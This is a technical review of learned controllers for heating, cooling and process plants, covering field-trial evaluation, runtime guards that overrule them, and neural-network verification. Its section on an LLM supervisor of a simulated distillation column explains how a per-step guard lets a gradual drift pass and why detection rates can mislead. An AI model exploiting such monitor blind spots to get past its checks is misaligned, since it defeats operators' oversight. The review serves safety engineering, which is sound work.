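In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy entirely on existing records, whereas the Trane controller ran occasional experiments on live equipment. They then used the policy to control the air-cooling units in a large commercial data centre. It set each unit's fan speed and valve opening directly, so a room with 11 units needed 22 commands at each step. Most data centres run each unit with its own PID loop, which operators tune by hand and keep conservative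 to prevent overheating.

Controlling the units together can save energy because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed move roughly as much air as one at full speed but use a quarter of the power. The difficulty is slowing the fans without creating a hot spot among the servers.

The reward subtracts the cube of every fan speed, a smaller cost for open valves, and a penalty for each temperature sensor in the aisles that supply the servers with cold air. For a temperature T and a safety threshold ρ, that penalty is proportional to

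$$\ln\left(1+e^{\,T-\rho}\right)$$

This penalty is almost zero well below the temperature limit, 0.69 at the limit, and about 5 when the air is five degrees too warm, so the policy learns to keep some distance from the limit. But the penalty is only one term in the sum that makes up the reward, and a large enough energy saving could outweigh it, so this reward cannot guarantee that the temperature stays within the limit.

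Zhan and colleagues built knowledge of the room into the model to keep the policy from overrating actions that the records do not contain. The model represents sensors and cooling units as a network in which nearby elements influence each other. They also used time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics keep the same form if time runs backwards. Training steers the policy away from actions whose predicted results differ greatly from the records or fit this symmetry poorly.

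The system saved 14 to 21 per cent of cooling energy in 2,000 hours of short and long experiments, without violating the safety or operational constraints. By the 3/n rule, 2,000 hours without a violation are still compatible with violations as often as about once every 28 days. The result is useful for a first deployment, but a data centre would expect much greater reliability from its cooling over several years.

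Violations are unacceptable at a production site, so the researchers ran riskier comparisons with other methods on real hardware in a small testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Their method was safe, effective and robust compared with the alternatives. However, the testbed had only one cooling unit, so it could not reproduce the coordination of many units, which is one of the main difficulties in the production room.

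### Two controllers in one house

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested RL and MPC for about a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Earlier peer-reviewed RL trials in homes that they knew of totaled 43 days. Both controllers sent a temperature setpoint to a heat pump's thermostat every hour and used the same simple thermal model of the house. Engineers fitted the MPC model in advance and left it unchanged. The RL controller began by imitating the existing controls, then updated its model and its priorities every night.

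| | Existing control | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Energy saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature (95% interval) | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3) |
| Energy saving, adjusted for indoor and outdoor temperature (95% interval) | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| People predicted to find the temperature uncomfortable | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

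Both controllers probably saved energy, since neither interval for the savings includes zero, but the trial doesn't show which saved more. The RL controller's estimated advantage of 2.8 percentage points has an interval that runs from 25 points in its favour to 20 points in favour of MPC. Daily energy use varied too much for 23 days per controller to reveal a small difference. Because the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of days, confirming a difference of 2.8 points would take about 60 times as much data, or roughly four years with each controller.

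The researchers ran MPC and the existing control in alternating periods during the winter of 2022–23 but ran RL two years later. This gap also weakens the comparison, and more days of testing would not fix it. They adjusted for outdoor temperature, but sunshine, the occupants' habits and the condition of the heat pump may also have changed. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues warn that differences in season and occupancy confound sequential comparisons like this one.

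The ranking also depends on whether the calculation adjusts for indoor temperature. The RL controller kept the rooms 1.6 °C cooler on average than the existing control, which accounts for more than half of its estimated saving. After the adjustment, MPC has the higher estimated saving, though again the difference could be due to chance.

The occupants reported discomfort three times under the RL controller. The first report came on the second day, when the house had cooled and the controller was still adjusting. The other two came about three weeks into the trial, when the rooms were at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that time of day. In those two cases, the controller met a target that did not fully describe what the occupants wanted.

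The RL model's estimate of how much the sun warmed the house also drifted below zero, which is physically impossible because it would mean that sunshine cooled the rooms. The controller still saved energy, and a fixed rule prevented any setpoint below 17 °C. So a successful month does not show that the model behind the controller is right, and this kind of error could matter more in a sunny spring than it did in an Indiana winter.

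### Communication failures

Faults in external software or measurement systems interrupted the RL trial five times, and the trial lost about seven days. Each fault took between half a day and two days of work to resolve. Mulayim and colleagues point out that a lost command can do more harm to a controller that keeps learning. Suppose it sends a higher setpoint that never reaches the thermostat, but the log records the command as carried out. The house stays cool, and the model learns from the next update that heating has little effect. They recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data for training.

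They also cite a longer trial, *Long-term experimental evaluation and comparison of advanced controls for HVAC systems* (Wang and Dong, 2024), which compared RL and two kinds of predictive control in a commercial test building for more than five months. Compared with the baseline, hierarchical data-driven predictive control saved more than 50 per cent of energy, RL 48 per cent and differentiable predictive control 30.6 per cent. Most control failures came from communication through the application programming interface (API), the software connection between the controllers and the building's systems, so a better policy would not have prevented them. A site can reduce the effect of such failures by deciding beforehand what the equipment should do when commands stop arriving, as the Trane system did by reverting to its rules.

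### Why reported savings vary so much

A controller that saved 48 per cent in one building was not necessarily better than one that saved 9 per cent in another, because older controls are easier to beat. In *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control*, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested three controllers in the same building. The reinforcement learning (RL) controller used 66 per cent less energy than the conventional baseline, while a modern set of rules with no learning used 45 per cent less. Compared with those rules, the RL controller saved about 38 per cent in the measured test and 21 per cent in a simulation of a full year.

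Trial design can also affect the reported savings. Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71 per cent of the papers they reviewed used methods that could give unreliable estimates of savings. The main problems included comparing a real controller with a simulated baseline, whose errors can be as large as the saving, and controlling only part of a building. In commercial buildings, trials that controlled only part of the building reported average energy savings of 27 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for whole-building trials.

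The third problem was short duration. Cost savings in homes averaged 57 per cent in tests of less than a week and 22 per cent in longer ones. A likely reason is that walls and floors store heat. A new controller can let the rooms cool and draw on that heat for a few days. When the trial ends, the old controller has to warm the walls again, and the energy for this is counted as part of its own use.

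The papers that avoided all three problems reported average cost savings of 13 per cent in commercial buildings and 16 per cent in homes. These averages mix RL with MPC, but they make the Trane results look realistic. Only 9 per cent of all the papers gave confidence intervals for their savings, and only 13 of the 104 discussed the cost of installing and maintaining the controller. In the house trial, Mulayim and colleagues estimated that one day of an engineer's time could cost as much as a typical home would save on energy over several years.

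### What short trials miss

Because the controllers alternated daily, the learned controller in each Trane trial ran for about 45 days. A fault that occurs once a year on average has about a 12 per cent chance of happening in that time, and a single occurrence would not show how the controller usually responds. Every hour of operation adds data to the energy comparison, so a trial can measure savings well and still provide almost no information about safety.

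Extreme weather is a similar problem, and margins tend to be smallest then. The Trane tests took place between the warm and cold seasons, so they covered a useful variety of conditions but few of the hottest days, when a plant near full capacity has little spare cooling to correct a mistake. The house trial did include severe cold, and on one such day the RL controller generally kept the rooms one to two degrees below the requested temperature.

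Equipment also changes too slowly for a trial to capture. Mineral deposits, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's performance over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once. A three-month test may miss both the worst condition and the sudden improvement. Daily retraining can help a controller adapt, but the policy that controls the worn equipment will then differ from the one tested in the trial.

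All these trials concerned heating and cooling, where temperatures usually change over minutes or hours. Their results are a poor guide to a production line, where a wrong movement can damage a product or injure someone before anyone can respond.

An average can also hide harm to one user, even in a long trial. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) simulate a building with two zones during a five-day cold spell. An advanced controller lets one zone cool slightly, which cuts that zone's heating cost by 18 per cent, from $10.17 to $8.34. But heat flows in from the neighbouring zone, whose heating cost rises by 4 per cent, from $30.49 to $31.70. The whole building saves only 1.5 per cent. If a different tenant pays to heat the second zone, that tenant pays more even though the trial shows savings.

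The neighbour in this example stays warm because its own heating makes up the difference, but users of a shared chiller plant may have no backup. The controller met the managers' constraints about as often as Trane's rules did, and Luo and colleagues inferred from this that occupants remained comfortable. Those figures were averages over the whole trial, so a clinic could have had several bad afternoons without changing them much. Reporting temperatures and breaches for each user, including the longest breach any of them experienced, would reveal such harm.

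## Simulation experiments with guards that can overrule the controller

A learned controller that saves energy in a field trial can still make a rare, damaging mistake, even if its reward penalizes such mistakes. A runtime guard can block or replace the action before it takes effect, as ENEOS's rule-based limits do in a simple form. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that a neural network produces an output even for a physically impossible state and has no way to signal that something is wrong.

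The guard can be much simpler than the controller, so engineers can verify the guard and its fallback and leave the controller unverified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this approach where complete verification is not feasible. Most experiments with guards take place in simulation, where researchers can provoke failures that plant owners would not allow.

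### Simplex: switching while recovery is still possible

The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers and software updates on safety-critical systems. It works as follows:

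1. Before operation, engineers work out the recoverable states, from which the trusted controller can keep the plant within its limits.
2. At each step, the learned controller proposes an action.
3. The monitor estimates where the plant could be by the next check if that action went ahead.
4. If all those states are recoverable, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over.

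Suppose the water in a tank must stay below 100 cm. The learned controller can raise the level by at most 2 cm a minute, and the trusted controller needs five minutes to stop the rise, so the level can climb another 10 cm after a switch. The last recoverable level is therefore 90 cm. A monitor that checks every minute has to switch at 88 cm, and one that checks every five minutes has to switch at 80 cm. In the second case, the learned controller can never use the top fifth of the tank, even if it could have done so safely.

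The monitor works without any information about the learned controller's internals. Its switching rule depends on how fast the plant can move and what the trusted controller can do in response, so engineers have to design a new rule for each system.

In the traditional Simplex architecture, the trusted controller keeps control permanently once it takes over, so a single false alarm ends the savings. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to hand control back and to retrain the neural controller after it proposes an unsafe action.

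Researchers disagree about how much proof the fallback needs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that puts most of the verification effort into the fallback, the monitor and the switch, and another that assumes nothing about the fallback's safety. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues take the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). They check the fallback during operation instead of proving it safe beforehand, so it can use model predictive control (MPC) or even be another neural network. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions between F-16 aircraft although they sometimes issued unsafe commands.

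### Shielding: blocking risky actions

A shield removes unsafe actions from the learned controller's options and lets it choose among the rest. Engineers write down a safety rule and build a simplified model of the plant. Software then calculates, for every combination of state and action, the risk of breaking the rule later, and the shield blocks any action whose risk is above a threshold δ:

$$A_{\text{allowed}}(s)=\{a:\ \text{risk}(s,a)\le\delta\}$$

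*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests shielding in a small grid world where an agent can slip into lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents broke the safety rule only a few times and earned high rewards early in training. An agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the rule throughout training, so the reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

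The shield needs at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which introduced the method, argues that this is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state. Building an exact safe set also takes a lot of computation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) puts the practical limit for a standard exact method at six continuous state variables. With 20 grid points per variable, six variables give 64 million combinations and seven give 1.28 billion. Rosenthal's simulated column has 82 variables. A neural network can approximate the safe set of a larger system and greatly reduce violations, but without the formal guarantee.

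### Predictive filters: changing the action as little as possible

A predictive filter does its calculation during operation. At each step it looks for a short plan that keeps the plant within its limits and starts as close as possible to the learned controller's proposal:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \lVert u_0-u_L\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad x_k\in X,\quad u_k\in U,\quad x_N\in S$$

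Here u_L is the proposal, u₀ is the action that the filter sends, and f is a model that predicts each state x from the one before. X and U contain the permitted states and actions. The plan must end in S, a set of states in which a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely, so the plan cannot end just before an accident. If the proposal is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. If the learned controller proposes opening a valve to 80 per cent and only plans that start at 65 per cent or less are safe, the filter sends 65. The rest of the plan serves as a backup if the filter finds no new plan at the next step.

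The limits can change during operation, for example when a chiller is out of service, because the filter reads them at every step. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) notes this advantage but warns that a filter that corrects only the next action can be too cautious or make the equipment oscillate. Altering actions can reduce performance too, so *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* recommends also testing candidate policies in a digital twin before they control a data centre.

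| Design | What engineers must know about the plant | Response to an unsafe action | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The states from which a trusted controller can recover | Hands control to the trusted controller | Unused operating range and lost performance after a switch |
| Shielding | Which actions are too risky in each state | Blocks it and leaves the controller to choose another | A calculation that grows rapidly with the number of variables |
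| Predictive filter | A model that predicts several steps ahead, and safe states in which to end | Changes it as little as possible | An optimisation at every step |

### An LLM supervisor on a distillation column

In July 2026, Rosenthal compared four set-ups on the same simulated column. The first used PID loops to hold the two compositions at fixed targets, and the second replaced the loops with a linear MPC. In the third, an LLM supervisor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave the MPC new targets every five minutes. The fourth added a guard between the LLM and the MPC.

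The main measure was the integrated absolute error (IAE), which adds up the distance between a measurement y and its specification over a run of length T:

$$\text{IAE}=\int_0^T \left|y(t)-y_{\text{spec}}\right|\,dt$$

The specification was 99 per cent of the lighter component at the top of the column and 1 per cent at the bottom. A composition that is off by one percentage point for an hour scores 0.01 × 60 = 0.6. A large, brief error can score the same as a small, lasting one, so the score alone is a poor guide to safety.

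The tests covered 16 operating points with different feed flows and compositions. The LLM had lower error than MPC when reaching distant targets, with an upper confidence limit of 0.361 on the ratio of its error to MPC's. When handling disturbances, its error was about ten times MPC's, with an upper confidence limit of 16 times.

The LLM was better at reaching targets than an MPC that relied on a linear model, which becomes inaccurate far from the point where engineers fitted it, but Rosenthal did not test a nonlinear MPC. About 416 of the LLM's 800 runs on that task also failed to finish. If those were the hardest runs, the ratio overstates the LLM's advantage. With another model, Nemotron-3-Super, only 33 of 800 runs finished. That model was also worse than MPC at rejecting disturbances, though its error was about twice MPC's, compared with ten times for the first LLM.

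All four set-ups can be compared on one disturbance at the normal operating point, a 20 per cent rise in feed flow. The error was 0.331 with PID and 0.013 with MPC, but adding the LLM to the MPC raised it to 0.133. The guard had nothing to block in this test and made almost no difference. In an additional trial, Rosenthal put the LLM above the PID loops, and the error rose to 1.02, about three times that of the PID loops alone. For routine operation, adding this supervisor would make control worse at a plant that already controls its column well.

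### What the guard prevented

Rosenthal's guard simulates ahead like a predictive filter, but it accepts or rejects a proposal whole:

1. It copies the current state of the simulated column.
2. It runs the copy forward 30 minutes with the proposed targets, assuming that the feed stays as it is.
3. It checks nine constraints on purity, the liquid held at each end of the column, physically possible flows and compositions, and the range of the actuators.
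4. If all nine hold, it passes the targets on. If one fails, or the simulation itself breaks down, it sends the last targets it accepted and logs the reason.

The guard contains no learned component, so an engineer can reproduce every decision. *From Detection to Action* applies a similar check to recovery plans from language models, but sends rejected plans back to the model for revision.

The most serious failure occurred when feed flow rose by 20 per cent at an operating point where it was already high. In six of ten runs, as the bottom composition drifted away from its specification, the LLM treated the drifting value as the new target. At another operating point, it did the same with the falling purity at the top in five of ten runs.

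| Set-up | First point: median error | First point: worst error | Second point: median error | Second point: worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM without guard | 6.40 | 11.46 | 2.41 | 9.48 |
| LLM with guard | 0.49 | 0.774 | 0.51 | 0.604 |
| LLM with clearer instructions, no guard | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The guard reduced the worst error by more than 90 per cent, but it did not restore good control. It checks each proposal separately, so it accepts a gradual drift as long as the next 30 minutes look safe. Suppose the LLM moves the bottom target from 1 per cent to 1.5, then 2, then 2.5, with each step staying below the 3 per cent limit. When a later proposal breaks the limit, the guard returns to 2.5, the last target it accepted, and holds the column there. None of the runs that Rosenthal checked returned to within 0.001 of the specification before the hour ended.

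Adding one instruction to the prompt worked better than the guard. The instruction clarified whether the LLM should hold the specification, and the LLM stopped following the drift in all ten runs at both points. But Rosenthal could write it only after seeing the failure, whereas the guard limited the damage without anyone needing to know the cause.

### What the 590 interventions were

The guard blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, and 534 of those blocks had little to do with dangerous behaviour by the LLM. The specification for the top product and the guard's upper limit were both 99 per cent. After several of the disturbances, the MPC settled between 0.004 and 0.063 percentage points above this value, and the guard counted that as a violation.

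In three of the five tests at the normal operating point, the guard therefore blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run, so the LLM had no influence after its first decision. At another operating point, where the LLM had behaved well without a guard, the guard rejected the specification itself at the first step. The guard had no earlier target to fall back on, so all 50 runs ended immediately. A target of 98.9 per cent would leave more than enough room for any of these overshoots, but Rosenthal did not test this.

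Rosenthal also writes that the guard corrected 318 "actively harmful" proposals. These overlap with the 534, since both figures are drawn from the same 590 blocks. The limit at 99 per cent caused 534 of the blocks, and other constraints caused 56. In 318 of the 590, the guard replaced a proposal that differed from the specification. In another 221 it replaced the specification with itself, and the remaining 51 ended the run. At least 262 of the 318 must therefore have been caused by the limit.

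The 318 proposals in the count were off specification and the guard replaced them, but some may not have caused harm. None of the categories seems to fit the 47 blocks in which the LLM was following a drift and the guard substituted a target that had itself drifted. The error over whole runs is better evidence of the guard's benefit. For example, after a 20 per cent fall in feed flow at the normal point, the guard cut the median error from 0.198 to 0.061.

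The guard's detection rate of 100 per cent is less informative than it looks, because a proposal counted as unsafe if the guard's own simulation predicted a violation. The guard therefore could not miss one. It accepted the early steps of the drift in every run, but these did not count as misses.

### Fixed priorities among control loops

Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, keep the process safe without simulating the future. They give each control loop its own LLM agent, which controls one variable, and resolve conflicts between agents with selectors, a standard device in process control. A selector receives several commands for the same actuator and passes on the highest or the lowest. If the temperature loop in a barn commands 40 per cent ventilation and the humidity loop commands 60, a selector that takes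 the maximum runs the fans at 60 per cent.

One experiment tested such guards on a simulated dairy barn over four days, with small language models that ran offline on a consumer graphics card and acted every five minutes. Engineers must know which variable matters most and which direction of change is safe, but they do not need a model that predicts the next half hour. The order of priority holds regardless of what the language models write.

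This guarantee covers only which loop's command is used, and that command can still be bad. If both agents in the barn request too little air, the selector passes on the larger value, which is still too low. Rosenthal's guard could catch that error if its simulation were accurate. It would also catch commands that are reasonable separately but harmful together, which a selector for a single actuator cannot detect.

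### Guards around reinforcement learning

Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, put a very simple guard around an RL policy that heats a simulated bedroom. The electricity grid operator sometimes asks the building to use less energy during a period of up to ten hours. The reward penalised the policy for missing such a request, but the policy still missed some. The guard divides the energy left in the budget by the time left and allows a tolerance τ above that average:

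$$u_{\max}=\min\left(1,\ \frac{E_{\text{left}}}{t_{\text{left}}}\,(1+\tau)\right)$$

If the remaining energy would keep the valve fully open for two hours and the period has four hours left, the valve can be open 50 per cent on average. With a tolerance of 20 per cent of that average, the guard caps the opening at 60 per cent. The tolerance shrinks towards the end of the period. The guard doesn't need a model of how the room warms, because it only tracks energy.

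| One simulated month | Conventional rules | RL, no requests | RL with requests | RL with requests and guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort (degree-hours) | 97.1 | 75.6 | 100.6 | 103.6 |
| Energy (kWh) | 134.6 | 68.0 | 63.7 | 69.0 |
| Cost (Swiss francs) | 40.75 | 21.41 | 18.07 | 19.42 |

With the guard, the controller met every request. Compared with the same policy without a guard, it used 8 per cent more energy, cost 7 per cent more and caused 3 per cent more discomfort. According to the paper's abstract, energy and cost improved, but these monthly figures do not support that. The controller still saved about half compared with conventional rules. The guard enforced only the grid operator's limit, not the occupants' comfort. Jüni and colleagues conclude that buildings may need to be excused from such requests in extreme weather.

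A guard on a robot has to react much faster. In *SHaRe-RL*, Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) trained a real robot arm to insert industrial connectors with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 mm. Their guard limits the force to 30 newtons in free space and to about 5 newtons once the arm touches something. The robot learned the task within three hours of practice. The proof that the force settles at the lower limit assumes rigid contact, in which the measured force equals the force commanded one step earlier.

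A policy can also come to depend on its guard. In the simulations in *CBF-RL* (2025), a robot policy trained only with a filter active performed well with the filter and markedly worse without it. A plant that trains its controller this way cannot treat the guard as optional, and its engineers should find out how the policy behaves if the guard fails.

### When the guard has the wrong model

The guard in Rosenthal's experiment used a simulation that was an exact copy of the plant, so its forecast could be wrong only if the feed changed. No real guard has this advantage, because a real column's digital twin would also have errors in its physics and sensor readings. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail.

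The danger is greater if the guard and the controller learned from the same data. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained guards on a learned model of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as the model expected. The existing guards reacted too late and the car crashed. One of them measured uncertainty by how much several networks disagreed, as the Trane chiller controller did. The disagreement stayed low because all the networks made the same wrong prediction.

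Cao and Bansal's own guard compares each prediction with the next sensor readings and becomes more cautious when the two differ. It steered the car away in time. On a real robot arm that received delayed camera images, it rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best competing guard. The method gives no formal safety guarantee, and a drifting sensor, like those in the Trane trials, could make a wrong prediction look right.

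More cautious guards can leave more tasks unfinished. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports a simulated task in which a robot pulled out a block. Without a guard, one policy failed in 44 per cent of attempts. With one guard, it failed in 51 per cent, a difference that might be due to chance. A more cautious guard cut failures to 15 per cent but overrode 38 per cent of the actions, and the share of unfinished attempts rose from 4 to 28 per cent. Stopping halfway is usually harmless for a robot arm, but a server room can overheat if its cooling system stops.

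In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require a policy to satisfy its constraints in several plausible models of the plant, which reduces the dependence on any single model. This helps only if at least one of the models is close to the real plant. They also note that certifying a policy as safe requires some assumption about how the plant behaves, which also applies to certificates issued before deployment.

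### When the fallback is unsafe

A fallback can fail because the equipment reaches its limits. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a simple backup controller overrides an RL policy when the predicted tilt of a simulated machine exceeds a threshold. The backup applies a corrective force proportional to the tilt. For example, if it applies 2 units of force per degree and the motor can deliver at most 20, the force cannot increase beyond 10 degrees, so the guard has to switch before then. The proof of the backup's stability also covers only a linear approximation of the machine. A simulated quadrotor drone failed the stability check, and the researchers kept it in the study to see what happens without a stability guarantee.

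A conventional controller can have the same weakness. Rosenthal's PID loops were a strong baseline at the normal feed flow, but their tuning did not carry over to flows 20 per cent higher or lower. If a guard fell back on those loops during a large change in feed, they would be running the column outside the range engineers had tuned them for.

A predictive filter also needs a rule for when no safe plan exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger add a second optimisation that permits violations at a penalty, so it always has a solution. It also steers the plant back towards states where the ordinary filter works. Their proof still depends on the model and on what the actuators can do. No fallback can get more cooling from chillers already at full output, so the guard has to intervene while they still have spare capacity.

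## Proofs and statistical certificates for learned policies

A runtime guard acts only once the controller is running the plant. Before then, engineers can try to prove that a policy will keep the plant within its limits, or they can simulate the policy under many conditions and estimate how often it would fail. A proof covers every state in a stated range, including those that tests miss, but it requires equations or reliable bounds for the plant. Simulation requires only a simulator, so it works for much larger plants, but it can show only that failures are rare in the kinds of conditions sampled.

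### A room that stays between 19 and 23 °C

Many of these proofs establish *forward invariance*. A set of states is forward invariant if a plant that starts in the set stays there at every later step under any permitted disturbance. To prove this, it is enough to show that a plant in any state in the set will still be in the set one step later under any permitted disturbance. The same argument then applies to every later step, so the proof doesn't require simulating years of operation.

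Suppose that the temperature of a room changes at each step according to

$$T' = 0.9\,T + 0.1\,T_{\text{out}} + u$$

T is the temperature now, T′ is the temperature one step later, and T_out is the outdoor temperature, which stays between 0 and 5 °C. The heating u, in degrees per step, comes from a neural network whose output is close to a simple linear law:

$$u = 1.85 - 0.5\,(T-21) + e$$

Here e is the network's departure from that law. To show that the room stays between 19 and 23 °C, write d for the distance from 21 °C and substitute the policy into the first equation:

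$$d' = 0.4\,d + 0.1\,(T_{\text{out}}-2.5) + e$$

Inside the band, d is at most 2 in either direction, so the first term contributes at most 0.8. The weather contributes at most 0.25. That leaves 0.95 for the network, because 0.8 + 0.25 + 0.95 = 2. If e stays within 0.95 in either direction at every temperature in the band, the room's temperature cannot leave the band.

The proof also assumes that the policy receives the true temperature, but sensors drift, as those in the Trane chiller trials did. If the sensor reads 2 °C too high, the linear law multiplies the error by 0.5 and supplies 1.0 too little heat. The total becomes 0.8 + 0.25 + 1.0 = 2.05, so the proof fails even if e is zero. The plant is unsafe in this case, although a failed proof doesn't always mean that. If the outdoor temperature stays at 0 °C, the room settles at 18.9 °C while the sensor reads a comfortable 20.9 °C.

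### Barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and reachable sets

A plant with several variables rarely has a safe set as simple as a temperature band. A reactor may tolerate high pressure only when it is fairly cool, for example. Engineers describe such a set with a barrier function B, which is zero or positive at states inside the set and negative outside. They then prove that one step can never take the plant from a non-negative value to a negative one:

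$$B(x)\ge 0\ \Rightarrow\ B(x')\ge 0$$

For the room, B could be 2 minus the distance from 21 °C. Finding a suitable function for a complicated plant is hard, so researchers often train a second neural network as B and then try to prove that it satisfies the condition.

A Lyapunov function shows that the plant moves back towards its target, which is a stronger guarantee than staying within limits. The function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If the outdoor temperature is 2.5 °C and e is zero, the room's distance from 21 °C shrinks to 40 per cent of its previous value each step, so the square of that distance is a Lyapunov function. A distance of 2 degrees becomes 0.8 and then 0.32. When the outdoor temperature varies between 0 and 5 °C, the room ends up within about 0.42 degrees of 21 °C instead of settling exactly there.

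Reachability analysis, which doesn't need such a function, starts from a set of possible states and calculates every state the plant could reach after one step, two steps and so on. If the room starts within 0.5 degrees of 21 °C and e is at most 0.2, the largest possible distance from 21 °C grows to 0.65, 0.71 and 0.73 degrees over the first three steps and never exceeds 0.75. For most plants, software cannot represent the exact set of reachable states, so it encloses the set in a simpler, slightly larger shape. The excess can accumulate from step to step until the enclosure crosses a limit the plant would never cross, which leaves the analysis inconclusive.

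### Bounding what the network does

In the room proof, only e depends on the neural network. A verifier covers every temperature between 19 and 23 °C by passing the whole range through the network layer by layer and tracking the lowest and highest values each neuron could take. Engineers could instead measure e at a thousand temperatures in that range, but the network might behave differently between two of them.

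These bounds are often too wide. Suppose that part of a network adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x), where x lies between −1 and 1. Each term is between 0 and 1, so bounding them separately gives an upper bound of 2 for the sum. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never both positive. Splitting the range at zero and analysing each half gives the correct maximum. The best current tools combine tighter bounds with repeated splitting, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes other methods, such as logical solvers and integer programming, and distinguishes verifying a network by itself from verifying it together with the plant it controls.

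An annual competition tests how well these tools work on networks by themselves. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, thirteen tools took part and faced 3,618 problems. A year earlier there were eight teams, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported. Four of the 2026 problem sets give an idea of the sizes involved:

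| Problem set | What the tool has to prove | Parameters in the network | Inputs | Problems solved by the best tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | Small changes to an image do not change its label | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| LinearizeNN | A controller stays close to a linear law within a region | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Cersyve | A safety certificate holds in the whole state space | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
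| LSNC-ReLU | A controlled aircraft model is stable | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |

LinearizeNN closely resembles the problem of bounding e in the room. Its controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and nine tools solved every problem in the set. Such a bound therefore seems practical for a controller with a few inputs, even if the network is fairly large.

Each proof about VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, covers only small changes to one picture, whereas a controller's safety certificate has to hold in every state the plant might enter. The networks in the control problems are therefore much smaller, and VGGNet16's size is a misleading guide to what tools can do for controllers. Even on the smallest control network, LSNC-ReLU, only two tools proved any of the 68 properties that were true. The model of the small drone was also a neural network, trained to approximate the real equations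 in a form that verifiers could handle. The stability proof applies to that approximation, and the drone itself may behave differently.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The tool in fourth place, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although two researchers had built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. The scoring can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On one set of 200 problems, ACT reported a proof for every problem, while the overall winner reported proofs for 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks for that set, although it gave ten incorrect answers on other sets. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. A plant that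 relies on a verifier today could at least run two independent ones.

### Controller and plant together

A second competition tests networks in closed loop, where each action changes the state that the network receives next. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on twelve benchmarks. The largest controlled systems, an aeroplane and a four-rotor drone, each have 12 state variables. The drone's controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the task is to prove that it brings the drone to the right height and holds it there within five seconds.

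One of the tools, CORA, proved this in 33 seconds. Of its 23 cases, it proved 14, found real violations in 7 and left 2 undecided. The violations are useful because each comes with a starting state from which the controller fails. In one of the undecided cases, a spacecraft approaches another for 40 seconds. Simulated runs looked stable, but the enclosure around the reachable states grew until it was too large to prove anything.

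Some of the successes also cover less than they seem to. CORA proved that a controller balances a pole on a moving cart only after the researchers shrank the range of each of the four starting values to 40 per cent of its original width, so the proof covers about 2.6 per cent of the original set of starting states.

Process plants are larger than these benchmarks and run for longer. Rosenthal's simulated distillation column has 82 variables, nearly seven times as many as the drone. The drone's five seconds contain 50 control decisions, which would take about four hours for a controller that acts every five minutes. A proof covering four hours could still be valuable if engineers repeated it from the current state during operation, but it wouldn't show that the plant stays safe for a year.

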